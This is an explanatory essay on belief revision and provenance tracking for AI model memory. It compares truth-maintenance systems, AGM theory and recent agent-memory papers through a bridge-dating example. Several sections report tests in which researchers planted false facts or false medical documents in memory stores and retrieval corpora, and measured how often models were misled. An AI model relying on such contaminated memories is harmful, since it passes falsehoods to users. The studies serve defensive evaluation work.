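Conflicts need an extra procedure, called dependency-directed backtracking. Suppose the assistant also assumes that the hobbyist is reliable, so 1931 and 1936 are both in. Doyle's program doesn't interpret its entries, so the reasoning program has to supply the rule that one bridge can't have two opening years. The backtracker traces the contradiction to the assumptions behind it and defeats one. If it defeats the assumption that the register is reliable, the ledger still supports 1931, so the backtracker has to run again. It doesn't use the sources' track records, so a designer would have to add that. It never removes a premise, so a contradiction that rests on premises alone stays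 in place.

The in and out labels do not show how much weaker a surviving claim has become. With the earlier prior of 5% for 1931 and the register's likelihood ratio of 18, an independent ratio of 10 from the ledger would make 1931 about 90% probable. Without the register, the probability would be 34%. Doyle's system would keep the date because one justification survives, but a 60% gate would not have admitted it on that justification alone. An assistant that stores each report's source could recalculate the probability and withdraw the date, or at least mark it for checking.

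### Beliefs that justify each other

Suppose the assistant learned from the hobbyist's page that the bridge opened in 1936, and concluded that the ferry closed that year. Later, having lost track of which belief came first, it recorded the ferry's closing as a reason to believe the opening date. Then someone discredits the page. Each date still has a justification as long as the other is accepted. A program that checked only whether each belief had at least one currently accepted reason would keep both indefinitely.

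Doyle's second condition rules this out by requiring that the beliefs can be listed in an order where each one's reasons come before it. Neither date can come first, so both go out. If a newspaper notice from 1936 independently reports the ferry's closing, the notice can come first, followed by the closing date and then the opening date, so both dates stay in.

The system allows circular justifications, which Doyle points out often arise from ordinary logical relationships among beliefs, but it does not let a belief depend on the circle alone. A test of fit does not have this restriction. After the hobbyist's page is gone, the two dates still agree with each other, and in the earlier constraint example their agreement would still add 3 to *W*, so a coherent cluster of false claims can outlast the source that started it.

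### De Kleer's sets of assumptions

Doyle's system describes one state of belief at a time. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-based TMS*, found this inadequate for comparing incompatible possibilities, as in diagnosing faulty circuits. His version labels each claim with the smallest sets of assumptions that are enough to support it. Here are the labels for the bridge, with "register" standing for "the register is reliable", and so on.

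| Claim | Sets of assumptions that support it |
|---|---|
| Tolls began in 1931 | {ledger} |
| The bridge opened in 1931 | {register}, {ledger} |
| The inspection was due in 2021 | {register}, {ledger} |
| A bus route crossed from 1932 | {register} |
| Buses crossed the year after opening | {register} |
| The bridge opened in 1936 | {hobbyist} |

The system computes a derived claim's label by combining the labels of its premises. The claim about the year after opening depends on the opening date, which the register and the ledger each support, and on the bus route, which only the register supports. The possible combinations are {register} and {register, ledger}. The system drops the larger set because the register is enough by itself.

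When two claims conflict, the program records the combinations of assumptions that led to the conflict, which de Kleer calls nogoods. Here they are {register, hobbyist} and {ledger, hobbyist}. The assistant can still keep two complete accounts side by side, one based on the register and the ledger and the other on the hobbyist. To find which claims hold without the register, it looks for those with a supporting set that doesn't include it. The tolls, the opening in 1931 and the inspection date all qualify. They also stayed in under Doyle's system, but here nothing has to be relabeled.

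Circular support also has no effect here. If two claims can each be derived only by using the other, no set of assumptions supports either one, so their labels stay empty.

The circuit program assumed that each component worked, predicted what the circuit should do, and compared the predictions with measurements. When they conflicted, at least one component in a particular set had to be faulty, and the best next measurement was the one that would reveal the most about the components still in doubt. The same reasoning applies to sources. Rejecting only the hobbyist would resolve both conflicts about the bridge, while trusting the hobbyist would mean rejecting two other sources. That favors 1931, unless the ledger's clerk copied the register.

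Keeping alternatives open takes extra storage. Twenty sources, each either reliable or unreliable, give more than a million combinations. The system stores only the smallest useful sets, but a claim that can be derived in many ways can still have a long label. De Kleer recommends the method for tasks that require exploring a good share of the possible solutions. The department might use it for the few bridges whose records conflict and keep a single set of labels for the rest.

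Dependency records can also save computation. In one of de Kleer's examples, a program must make three yes-or-no choices, each requiring a slow calculation. Trying every combination separately takes 24 calculations. A simple search that backs up one step at a time takes 14, but eight of those repeat results the program had already found and erased.

### Revising beliefs without recording reasons

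A rival theory has no place for justifications. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published it in 1985, and it is known by their initials as AGM. It represents what an agent believes as a set of propositions, usually including everything that follows from them, and defines three operations:

- **Expansion** adds a claim, even if the result is inconsistent.
- **Contraction** removes a claim, along with enough others that the claim no longer follows from what is left.
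- **Revision** adds a claim and keeps the result consistent. To revise by *A*, the agent first contracts by "not *A*", then expands by *A*.

Each change should remove as little information as possible, because information is hard to acquire. There is often more than one way to do this. Suppose the assistant holds that the bridge opened in 1931 and that the ferry ran until 1936. If it must withdraw the claim that both are true, it can give up either date. AGM uses a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, which orders beliefs from the first to give up to the last. The assistant gives up the less entrenched date, or both if they are equally entrenched.

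This ordering also determines what else goes with a belief. Gärdenfors's example concerns Oscar, who may wear his hat only because it is raining. In the bridge's case, suppose the assistant has to give up the 1931 opening. Whether it also gives up the 2021 inspection depends on which of these it holds more firmly:

- If the bridge didn't open in 1931, the inspection was still due in 2021.
- If the bridge didn't open in 1931, the inspection wasn't due in 2021.

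If the first is more entrenched, the inspection date stays. If the second is, the inspection date goes.

Two assistants could have exactly the same beliefs even though one calculated the 2021 inspection date from the opening date and the other copied it from a signed inspection order. If both withdraw the 1931 opening date, the first should also drop the inspection date and the second should keep it. Their beliefs alone can't explain this difference, so AGM has to represent it in the ordering. The theory doesn't say how an agent should update that ordering, and the obvious way for an assistant would be to look up where each date came from. Pollock and Gillies similarly argue in *Belief Revision and Epistemology* that a theory based only on an agent's beliefs and the logical relations among them cannot work, and that it has to consider the arguments that support the beliefs.

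### Whether reasons are worth remembering

Doyle's system reflects what belief revision calls the foundations approach, in which an agent should hold a derived belief only if it has a noncircular argument for that belief from basic beliefs. In the coherence approach, which AGM represents, an agent can keep a belief as long as it fits with the agent's other beliefs, regardless of how the agent acquired it.

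In *The dynamics of belief systems* (1990), Gärdenfors defends the coherence approach partly by arguing that it is "intellectually extremely costly to keep track of the sources of beliefs" and that the benefits are much smaller, because people seldom have to withdraw a justification. In his view, a belief that has caused no trouble can stay even if its original reason has gone. He also thinks that the entrenchment ordering can represent much of what reasons represent. One claim counts as a reason for another if giving up the first means giving up the second. He recognizes that this definition allows three claims to be reasons for one another in a circle.

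The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1986 that the foundations approach doesn't describe how people revise their beliefs. In experiments, people rarely remember why they believe something, and they often keep a belief after the original evidence for it has been completely discredited. Harman also defended this persistence as rational. Under his principle of conservatism, a person may keep fully accepting something unless there is a special reason to stop.

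Doyle replies that a program need not copy human memory. People might prefer a system that reasons differently if it gives them better results. He also shows how to add Harman's principle to a truth-maintenance system, by giving every belief an extra justification that holds until someone directly challenges that belief. This would suit the roads department poorly, because a note discrediting the register doesn't mention the bus route, so the system would keep the claim about the bus route. As for minimal change, Doyle's program is already designed to alter as few labels as possible.

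Doyle objects that Gärdenfors never compared how much computation the two methods need. When justifications have no out-lists, the time needed to update the labels grows at worst with the cube of the number of beliefs involved, and is usually much less. With out-lists, it can grow exponentially, but a standard way of storing a fixed entrenchment ordering also takes exponential time to consult. If the ordering contained all the information in the reasons, updating it would take about as much work as updating the reasons. A new inference is also easier to record as a reason than as a change to a ranking of every belief.

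*On the Relation Between the Coherence and Foundations Theories of Belief Revision* later proved the two theories mathematically equivalent. The choice between them is therefore largely practical and depends on whether recording reasons is easier than maintaining a suitable ordering.

Gärdenfors's argument is strongest when beliefs seldom lose their support. That may be true of most things an adult believes, but not of claims collected from web pages. If a well-calibrated gate admits claims at 60% confidence, up to two in five of the claims it admits could be false. A designer who lowers the threshold because mistakes are easy to undo will have to undo more of them, and so will have more use for a record of the reasons behind each claim.

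### How language models respond to lost support

A language model might not need such records if it could work out for itself what should survive. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. In the simplest task, the model had to choose the candidate who had priority or, if nobody did, the one with the highest score. The models nearly always chose correctly. The researchers then withdrew the candidate's priority and asked again.

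In half the cases the same candidate also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same. In the other half, a different candidate had the highest score. The table shows accuracy after the withdrawal on this task and on three reasoning tests, averaged over the ten models.

| Task | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with brief reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% |
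| FOLIO (logic) | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% |
| bAbI (tracking events) | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% |

On three of the four tasks, the models did much worse when they should have kept their answer. They often dropped a conclusion because it had lost one reason, even though it still had some support. In some written explanations, they excluded the candidate who had lost priority instead of comparing all three scores. Harman described nearly the opposite habit in people, who keep beliefs that have lost their support.

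In cases where the answer should stay, asking the models to review the remaining evidence raised accuracy by an average of only 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for a general instruction to be accurate. Training on one kind of task helped much more, but the improvement carried over only modestly and unevenly to other kinds. Larger models may do better. Still, the candidate task is about as simple as such a problem can be, with all the evidence in front of the model, whereas an assistant's evidence may be spread over thousands of entries.

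### PACMI and its four states

Several research groups have therefore gone back to recording dependencies outside the model. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, describe their system as a truth-maintenance system for agent memory written in ordinary language. It replaces the labels "in" and "out" with four validity states, which raise or lower an entry's chance of being retrieved.

| State | Meaning | Change to retrieval score for a question about the present |
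|---|---|---|
| Active | Supports current reasoning | +0.12 |
| Needs verification | Depends on something that has changed | +0.04 |
| Historical only | Kept mainly for questions about the past | −0.10 |
| Superseded | Newer evidence has replaced it | −0.22 |

Suppose the store contains the claim that a bridge can carry 20 tonnes. That claim supports another, that fire engines can cross, which an emergency plan uses. If a new notice lowers the limit to 10 tonnes, a language model compares the notice with the stored entries and marks the old limit superseded. The program then follows the links, marking the claim about fire engines "needs verification" and the plan "historical only". It deletes nothing, so the assistant can still report the old limit.

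The researchers tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six memories, one new piece of evidence and three questions. One question asked about the present, one asked about the past, and one wrongly assumed that the old fact still held. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, and the best other method answered 90%. The whole difference came from the questions with the outdated assumption, on which PACMI scored 97% and the other method 71%. A method that rewrote old memories in place answered only 42% of the questions about the past correctly.

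Following the links contributed little to these answers. Without that step, PACMI made 11 errors instead of 3, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). Wang and colleagues explain that the store held only seven entries and retrieval supplied five of them, nearly always including the new evidence, so the model could usually work out the consequences itself. Following the links might matter more with a larger store. A separate check for outdated assumptions in the question had a much larger effect. Without it, the system wrongly answered 50 of the 100 questions that contained such assumptions.

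They also warn that the benchmark gave PACMI the dependency links but did not give them to the other methods. Every case had the same two-link chain, so PACMI's perfect score at finding affected memories shows only that the program follows links correctly. No case included a dependent claim that should have survived on other support, and PACMI's rule would mark such a claim "needs verification". In the bridge example, it would mark the 1931 opening for checking when the register was withdrawn, even though the ledger still supported it. This is more cautious than Doyle's system, and given the drop from 90% to 34%, the caution may sometimes be right.

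### Finding the links

*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao et al., 2026) introduces StateGraph, which infers the links between an assistant's entries from past conversations. It first selects pairs that might be connected, for example because they concern the same event or because the user said "since" or "so we can". A language model then assesses whether the second entry would still hold if the first were no longer valid and everything else stayed the same. If it would not, the link is strict. If the first entry only adds support for the second, the link is weak. If the first makes no difference, the two are merely related, and StateGraph ignores the pair.

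After withdrawing an entry, StateGraph withdraws those that strictly depend on it only if they have no other support, as Doyle's system would. On 50 cases that the researchers wrote, it identified the affected entries better than their reimplementation of CUPMem, an earlier method. On a 100-point score combining precision and recall, StateGraph scored 6.9 points higher for entries one link away and 26.0 points higher for entries three or more links away. It used about 12,500 tokens and took 92 seconds per case, compared with 3,500 tokens and 45 seconds for simple retrieval and 90,600 tokens and 341 seconds for CUPMem.

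A link may be easier to record when the assistant first draws the conclusion. Tether, from *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), does this for agents that publish software and data. Suppose a library passes an agent's check because a model it uses passes, and the model passes because its signing key is valid. Weeks later somebody revokes the key. The announcement names only the key, so it doesn't contradict the stored entry that the library passed.

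Tether stores each result with the exact versions it depends on. Before showing the agent a passing result, it searches the whole store for a failure anywhere in that chain of dependencies. If it finds one, it marks the result as unsettled, and the agent has to check again. The same happens if anything in the chain has a newer version, which causes some unnecessary checks.

In long simulated histories, agents with an ordinary memory of separate facts published 62% of the items that had failed because of something they depended on. Agents using Tether published 0.3% of them and made 37% fewer checks than agents that verified everything. Canceling every stored result after any failure was equally safe but took 32% more checks than Tether. Agents with ordinary memory still published 25% of the failed items when they could see the entire store at once, so they did not publish failed items only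 because the relevant entry was out of view.

These results depend on the agent seeing the links at the right time. When the user pasted in the dependencies along with the request to verify, Tether recorded 99.8% of them. When the dependencies came up in a separate session, the share of failing items published rose to between 9.4% and 22.1%. The task also suits the method unusually well, because a library passes only if everything it depends on passes, so one failure is always enough to overturn the result. A historical date can have several sources, any of which might be enough to support it.

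The papers on PACMI, StateGraph and Tether share a first author, Yiqi Wang, and each team built its own test, so the results need confirmation from other groups. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides related evidence. It uses a language model to turn each remark in a conversation into updates to a map of dependencies, and an ordinary program to follow the map. The paper proves that withdrawing a premise flags exactly the conclusions with a recorded path to it. Separate assertions of the same claim have separate entries, so one can be withdrawn while another stays. The proof covers only the dependencies that the model recorded, so a conclusion whose link it missed will stay.

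### What provenance adds, and what it costs

A test of fit can find a mistake's consequences only if they clash with the correction. If the store replaces 1931 with 1936 and contains the ninety-year rule, a program can detect that the 2021 inspection date no longer fits. But if the register were discredited and nobody supplied a better date, the bus route from 1932 would still fit with everything left in the store, although the assistant would no longer have any evidence for it.

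Provenance cannot show that 1931 was wrong. Someone has to notice a conflict or check the source, and Doyle's program had to be told which claims contradicted each other. Checking whether claims agree helps find an error, and the record of reasons helps determine which other claims it affects.

Rechecking memories helps less when later records explicitly replace earlier ones. *TRACE* (Xiong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a system of the same name that rechecks an agent's memories when the agent rejoins a team after an absence. The system had no consistent advantage on explicit replacements. When a change undermined an earlier memory only indirectly, TRACE raised overall accuracy by 18.5 to 27.5 percentage points over the strongest of the simpler methods, depending on the model, and used about 2.3 times as many tokens. In a separate comparison on indirect changes, CUPMem, which works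 out the consequences as it writes each memory, scored 81% compared with TRACE's 59%, but used four times as many tokens as TRACE.

Once the links exist, following them takes little computation. A program by He and colleagues can list everything that depends on a premise in under a microsecond after 2,000 turns of conversation. Most of the computation goes into having a language model identify the links and into checking the claims that lose their support. PACMI made 400 extra model calls in its test, compared with 100 for the other methods that updated their memories, mostly because PACMI examined every question for outdated assumptions.

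Mistakes in the links matter more than the space the links take up. A missing link leaves an unsupported claim in use, while an unnecessary one causes an unnecessary check. If an assistant records 90% of its links, and the omissions are independent, it will trace a consequence three links away only 73% of the time. At Tether's best rate of 99.8%, the figure is 99.4%. The assistant is most likely to record a link correctly when it draws the conclusion. To calculate that the inspection was due in 2021, it has to look up the opening date, so it can store a reference to that entry at the same time.

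## What knowledge graphs and agent memories do in practice

Wikipedia's editors have put references beside claims for about two decades. The site's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check a claim against a reliable published source. Anyone can tag an unsourced sentence "citation needed", a label that first appeared in 2006, and other editors can then add a source or remove the sentence.

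### Wikipedia's sources and Wikidata's constraints

Since 2018, Wikipedia's editors have also kept a public list of sources they often argue about. After open discussion, they rate each one as generally reliable, generally unreliable, deprecated, blacklisted, or without a consensus. Editors can still reject particular claims from a well-rated source and can sometimes use a poorly rated one. The ratings come from editors' opinions of each source, not from a count of checked claims, so the list only resembles a set of track records.

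Fit with other claims has a smaller official role on Wikipedia. Under its ban on original research, an editor can't write that the bridge must have opened in 1936 because the ferry ran until then, unless that argument appears in a published source. The editor could still mention the ferry on the article's discussion page as a reason to look for a better source than the register.

Wikidata, the knowledge graph that volunteers build alongside Wikipedia, has more automatic checks on consistency. According to EncycloReader, a site that copies Wikipedia's articles, each property accepts only certain types of value, so an "official website" has to be a web address. Editors can also attach constraints to a property, such as a rule that a bridge has only one opening date. Breaking a constraint usually produces a warning but doesn't block the edit.

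Wikidata does not require references, according to *Reference*, Library Carpentry's glossary for new users. Editors can also store contradictory statements, which is why *Assessing the Reliability and Scientific Rigor of References in Wikidata*, by Schuster, Anjomshoaa and Polleres, describes references as crucial. *On assessing weaker logical status claims in Wikidata cultural heritage records* lists ways to mark a doubtful statement, such as giving it a lower rank with a reason, or adding a note on the circumstances of its source. An editor could therefore store both 1931 and 1936 with their references, rank 1931 lower, and give the flood as the reason.

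By one published count, more than 73% of Wikidata's statements have at least one reference. In 2026, Wikimedia Deutschland, which develops Wikidata, began work on a monthly figure for only the properties that require references. The task's page, Wikimedia Phabricator's *Reference Completeness of Wikidata's Data*, mentions a parallel measure of how many statements satisfy mandatory constraints. The two measures will track sourcing and consistency, but a statement can have a reference and satisfy every constraint even if its source is wrong.

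### Google's Knowledge Vault

Volunteers can't fill a large graph by hand. In 2013, Freebase had no birthplace for 71% of the people in it and no nationality for 75%. Google's Knowledge Vault, an early attempt to fill such gaps from the web, scored each triple by the evidence on web pages and by its fit with the existing graph. Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues (2014) describe its three parts in *Knowledge Vault*.

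First, extraction programs read text, page layouts, tables and webmasters' annotations, and produced 1.6 billion candidate triples. For each triple, the system recorded the programs' confidence scores and the number of websites it came from, counting each website only once as a rough guard against repetition.

Second, two programs estimated each triple's probability from Freebase alone. One followed chains of links and learned, for example, that two people who share a child are often married, and that people often attend the same school as a sibling. The sibling rule had a precision of 55%. The other program was a small neural network that learned which combinations of entities and relations tend to be true.

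Third, a trained classifier combined the two kinds of evidence. In the paper's example, the extraction programs found two indirect statements suggesting that the hockey player Barry Richter attended the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and gave the claim a probability of 14%. Freebase recorded that he was born and raised in Madison, and including this raised the probability to 61%, almost a tenfold increase in the odds.

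The researchers compared the signals using the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a system ranks a random true triple above a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5. They first took their labels from Freebase, then had raters research a sample of triples from ten relations, and left out 305 that the raters couldn't settle.

| Evidence | Labels from Freebase | Labels from people |
|---|---|---|
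| Fit with the graph | 0.943 | 0.843 |
| Extraction from pages | 0.872 | 0.852 |
| Both | 0.959 | 0.869 |

Fit looks far better than extraction when judged against Freebase's labels, but slightly worse when judged against human labels. This is probably because the programs that measured fit were trained on Freebase. The researchers hid the test triples from these programs, but the remaining entries could still share patterns and omissions with the labels. On the human labels, adding fit to extraction improved the score by only 0.017.

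Combining the signals made a bigger difference to the number of triples with a probability above 90%, which rose from about 100 million with extraction alone to 271 million. About a third of the 271 million were not yet in Freebase.

These results apply to gaps in a graph that already has related entries. The researchers removed triples at random, so a person's other facts usually remained. They note that if they had removed everything about a person, the programs that measured fit would have had nothing to compare a triple with. A roads department would face the same problem with a bridge that was entirely new to its records.

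This also did not test fit against track records, because the classifier could learn which extraction programs were reliable but had no accuracy estimate for each website. Google added those estimates the following year in Knowledge-Based Trust.

### A-MAC's five factors

Agent memories are smaller than knowledge graphs and usually hold what somebody said in a conversation. Zhang and colleagues built a gate called A-MAC that scores each candidate memory from 0 to 1 on five factors and admits it if the weighted sum of the scores reaches a threshold. They chose the weights and threshold that gave the best F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. The full gate's F1 was 0.583, with a precision of 0.417 and a recall of 0.972. The best rival, A-mem, had an F1 of 0.541. The table shows the results of removing each factor.

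| Factor | How A-MAC measures it | F1 without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | Rules that favor lasting information, such as preferences, over passing states | 0.476 | 0.107 |
| Novelty | Difference from the most similar stored memory | 0.555 | 0.028 |
| Utility | A language model's rating of future usefulness | 0.560 | 0.023 |
| Confidence | Word overlap with earlier turns of the conversation | 0.568 | 0.015 |
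| Recency | A score that halves about every 69 hours | 0.570 | 0.013 |

Only the confidence factor concerns whether a memory is correct, and removing it made little difference. This is partly because the labels measured usefulness rather than truth, so a false entry that looked useful could count as a success.

Word overlap is also a crude test of support. Suppose an engineer says "the bridge opened in 1936". The false memory "the bridge opened in 1931" shares four of its five words in the same order and scores 0.8, while the accurate paraphrase "traffic first crossed in 1936" shares only two and scores 0.4.

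The novelty factor penalizes corroboration. If a second archive independently confirms a stored date, its report scores lower because it closely resembles the existing entry. Discarding the report saves space, but a gate that does so should at least add the second archive to the entry's provenance.

None of the factors in A-MAC's score measures how often a speaker has been right. When a new memory conflicts with a stored one, A-MAC keeps the one with the higher total score, so a visitor's recent remark could replace an engineer's older one.

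The results should be treated with some caution. The simplest counts that fit the published precision and recall are 84 admitted memories, including 35 of the 36 worth keeping. With those counts, three more wrong admissions would lower F1 by about as much as removing the confidence factor did. The paper also reports F1 scores of 0.482 for personal conversations and 0.338 for professional ones, which together make up the same 225 test cases. The overall F1 must lie between the scores for the two groups, so the reported 0.583 can't come from the same decisions as those scores.

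### ConsistencyGate and a store that starts out correct

*ConsistencyGate* describes a gate that checks support more directly. For each candidate fact, it does the following:

1. Give a language model the fact and the text that should support it.
2. Have the model rate the support from 0, for contradiction, to 1, for full support.
3. Repeat this five times and average the ratings.
4. Admit the fact if the average is at least 0.7.

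The researchers tested the gate on equal numbers of true and false facts. In two of the three tests, they took real conversations and changed one detail of a fact, such as the country somebody had moved from. The third used synthetic texts. These are the results with the language model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | False entries without the gate | False entries with it | True facts admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
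| LoCoMo-Contam (long conversations) | 50% | 34.1% | 58% |
| MSC-Contam (shorter conversations) | 50% | 36.7% | 93% |
| MemContam (synthetic) | 50% | 1.2% | 100% |

The gate rejected many true facts in the long conversations because the evidence was often implicit or spread over many turns. The synthetic test was much easier because it used only five short source texts, a related model had written the false facts, and some of those facts had a contradictory clause added at the end. The researchers treat the 1.2% as an upper bound on performance.

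Going by the percentages, the gate admitted 29 of 50 true facts and 15 of 50 false ones in the first test, and 38 of 41 and 22 of 41 in the second. Passing the gate therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.9 in the first test and 1.7 in the second, slightly worse than the ratio for the hobbyist's page. With a better judge, Llama 3.3 70B, the ratio in the first test was about 4.

A pool in which half the candidates are false is also unusually bad. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 candidates are false. At the first test's rates, the gate would reject 70 falsehoods and 378 truths. Even if a false entry did 1.5 times as much harm as a lost truth, the department would do better without the gate. At the second test's rates, the gate would reject 46 falsehoods and 66 truths, which is roughly break-even at the same harm ratio.

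Averaging ten ratings instead of one raised precision on the synthetic data only from 0.931 to 0.944. Repeated ratings from one model share its mistakes, so they are more like copies of one report than independent reports.

Before both conversation tests, the researchers placed the correct version of every tested fact in memory. The gate checked each candidate, including the planted errors, against this memory. This setup also limited the effect of the gate's decisions on later answers, whose F1 score in the long conversations went from 0.227 to 0.230.

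The tests therefore don't show how the gate behaves when the store is wrong. A rough calculation assumes that, in the long conversations, the gate admits 58% of claims that match the store and 30% of claims that contradict it, regardless of whether the claims are true. If a fifth of the relevant entries were wrong, and the false candidates matched those entries, the gate would admit 52% of the true claims and 36% of the false ones. Its likelihood ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5. If half the entries were wrong, passing the gate would be no evidence that a claim is true.

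### What a gate loses by rejecting true memories

*Memory Is a Derivation* (Liu and Zhao, 2026) measured both kinds of error on 400 memories that existing systems had written from conversations. Of the 391 that could be classified, the earlier conversation supported 313 and did not support 78. The labels came mainly from language models, though human reviewers agreed with 96% of a sample.

Incomplete citations caused some of the wrong rejections. The cited passages did not fully support 42.5% of the memories in one set of conversations and 51.0% in the other. For about 60% of these memories, the missing support was elsewhere in the earlier conversation. Given that wider evidence, the model Gemma kept 95.5% of the memories it supported, up from 58.0% with only the cited passages.

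Even with the wider search and a check of each memory's details, the gates admitted most of the unsupported memories.

| Model judging the memories | Supported memories kept | Unsupported memories admitted | Share of the resulting store with support |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 91% | 77% | 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94% | 59% | 86% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% | 88% | 82% |

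Related facts made unsupported combinations harder to catch. In one conversation, Sharon Brown hoped to establish a sports academy and had a supportive social network. The memory system wrote that she was building the academy with her network's support. In controlled examples of this kind, the models accepted 65% to 88% of invalid combinations when the conversation contained the related facts. When irrelevant passages replaced those facts, the models accepted at most 10%. Judging claims by fit has this weakness because the surrounding facts can make a claim plausible without establishing it.

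More thorough checking also led some models to reject more valid memories. Liu and Zhao had the models verify four additional true details without changing the memory or the evidence. The share of valid memories admitted fell from 93.3% to 2.6% with Gemma and from 97.4% to 35.5% with Llama, but barely changed with Qwen.

To measure the harm, they gave a model a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and asked it questions that depended on that memory. The failure rate was 84 to 93 percentage points higher with the distorted memory than with the correct one, and 93 to 99.5 points higher with no memory. If both kinds of failure were equally harmful, the best admission threshold would be just under 50% instead of 60%, and the register's 1931 date would be a borderline case.

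The department shouldn't adopt that threshold directly. The test covered only questions that needed the missing memory, and many stored facts never come up again. It also treated a failure to answer like a wrong answer, although an assistant may do less harm by giving no inspection date than by giving a false one.

Checking an entry when it is first stored also can't protect it from later rewriting. In Liu and Zhao's study, systems repeatedly merged and condensed their memories, and the share of Gemma's memories that had changed the timing of an event rose from 8.4% to 69.7% after four rounds. A memory could also come to describe a plan as something that had already happened. Liu and Zhao did not hold everything else constant across the rounds, so the increase may have several causes, but it is a good reason to check an entry again whenever a program rewrites it.

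### A second gate when the agent reads

Some systems also filter memories after retrieving them. *What to Admit and How to Present* (Liu and Ding, 2026) tested retrieved memories that conflicted with evidence supplied alongside the question. With unfiltered memories, the stored claim misled the model in 91.7% of cases. Filtering the memories and labeling their permitted uses lowered the rate only to 82–85%, compared with 0% when the model had no memories.

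A system can store a claim without asserting it, but if the assistant retrieves "the hobbyist gives 1936" whenever someone asks for the opening date, the model may use that date despite a warning label. The department would be safer keeping such entries out of ordinary retrieval and showing them only to an archivist or a checking program.

Filtering has a drawback here too. Liu and Ding's two methods reduced failures across their four tasks by 6.7 and 8.8 percentage points, but made the model miss useful personal preferences 7.6 and 5.3 points more often.

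Provenance can make filtering more precise. In *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied memories that were relevant but ineligible because they belonged to another person, were out of date, or concerned something the user had asked the agent to forget. In 72 test cases, a filter that used recorded metadata preserved the evidence the agent needed. Two filters that read only the text caught no violations when they could exclude at most 1% of the needed entries. The test measured eligibility rather than truth, but it shows that an entry's history can be hard to recover from its wording.

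### Ranking documents by type of source

A retrieval system can also favor reliable sources when choosing which documents to show the model. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tests this on 120 health documents. Its system gives each type of source a weight, such as 0.95 for peer-reviewed research, 0.90 for government, 0.50 for blogs and 0.30 for AI-generated text. It multiplies each document's similarity to the question by its source's weight and returns the five documents with the highest scores. A blog post with a similarity of 0.8 would score 0.40, below a peer-reviewed paper with a similarity of 0.5, which would score 0.475.

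Over ten questions, precision at five (the share of relevant documents among the five returned) rose from 0.48 to 0.72, but a document counted as relevant if it was on topic, even if it was inaccurate. The researchers also planted ten documents with false medical claims, and the results for these are more informative about admission. The planted documents took up 16 of the 50 returned places without the weights and 14 with them. The weights made the result worse on two of the ten questions.

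The planted documents all carried labels with low weights, so the test assumed that the system could identify a poor source from its metadata. The researchers also set the weights by hand. Their scheme would give every page of the engineer's register the weight set for government sources, including the pages that the flood had ruined. *ConflictRAG* (2026) calculated source credibility with a formula that weighs several criteria, which did 7.1% better than hand-made rules. Neither method rates a source by how often its past claims proved correct when checked.

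### Whether language models heed a source's credibility

If the system retrieves conflicting documents, the language model has to decide between them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) cites an earlier benchmark, Learn2Discern, that distinguishes two ways this can fail. The model may misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge correctly and then not use that judgment.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models pairs of tables with different values for the same fact about a fictional person, building or event. Both values were plausible, so the models could choose between them only by the named sources. Most models gave more weight to government sources than to newspapers, and more to newspapers than to individuals or social media accounts. They also favored newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers, although Google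 had found almost no correlation between a website's popularity and its accuracy.

Repetition could reverse the models' ranking of sources. The researchers set a government source against social media accounts in three ways and measured how much each changed the models' preference compared with using a single account.

| What the social media side provided | Average change |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from different accounts | 34 percentage points |
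| One table credited to two accounts | 6 points |
| The same account's table, shown twice | 30 points |

The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources. When tables were repeated, they favored the social media claim over the government's. Telling them to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Further training one small model and prompting it about credibility removed up to 79% of the effect of repetition. For a roads department with duplicate entries in its store, it is easier to merge them before the model reads them and keep a list of their separate origins.

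Stating a source's accuracy as a number does not guarantee that a model will use it properly. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested versions of Qwen and Gemma on questions with four possible answers, adding a hint from a source with a stated accuracy *r*. By Bayes's rule, the hint should change the log odds of its answer by

ln(3*r* / (1 − *r*))

When there are three possible wrong answers, a source's vote in Accu should have a weight of 2.5 if the source is right 80% of the time, zero if it is right 25% of the time, which is no better than guessing, and −1.1 if it is right only 10% of the time. Both models moved toward the suggested answer even when the stated accuracy was 25% or lower. They moved away from it when the prompt said in words, instead of with a number, to distrust the source. A designer who has a measured accuracy should therefore calculate the weight in ordinary code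 instead of leaving it to the model.

Models can also identify bad evidence and still use it. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources gave different estimates of a quantity. One source disagreed with the rest and supported its estimate with statistics that were impossible for its sample. In a business example, it claimed a margin of error 50 to 60 times narrower than a sample of 2,400 customers allows.

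All six models identified the flaw at least 95% of the time when asked to review that claim alone. In the conversation, Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the claim in its written reasoning only 15% of the time, and it still endorsed the source in about two thirds of those cases. Across models and subjects, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did.

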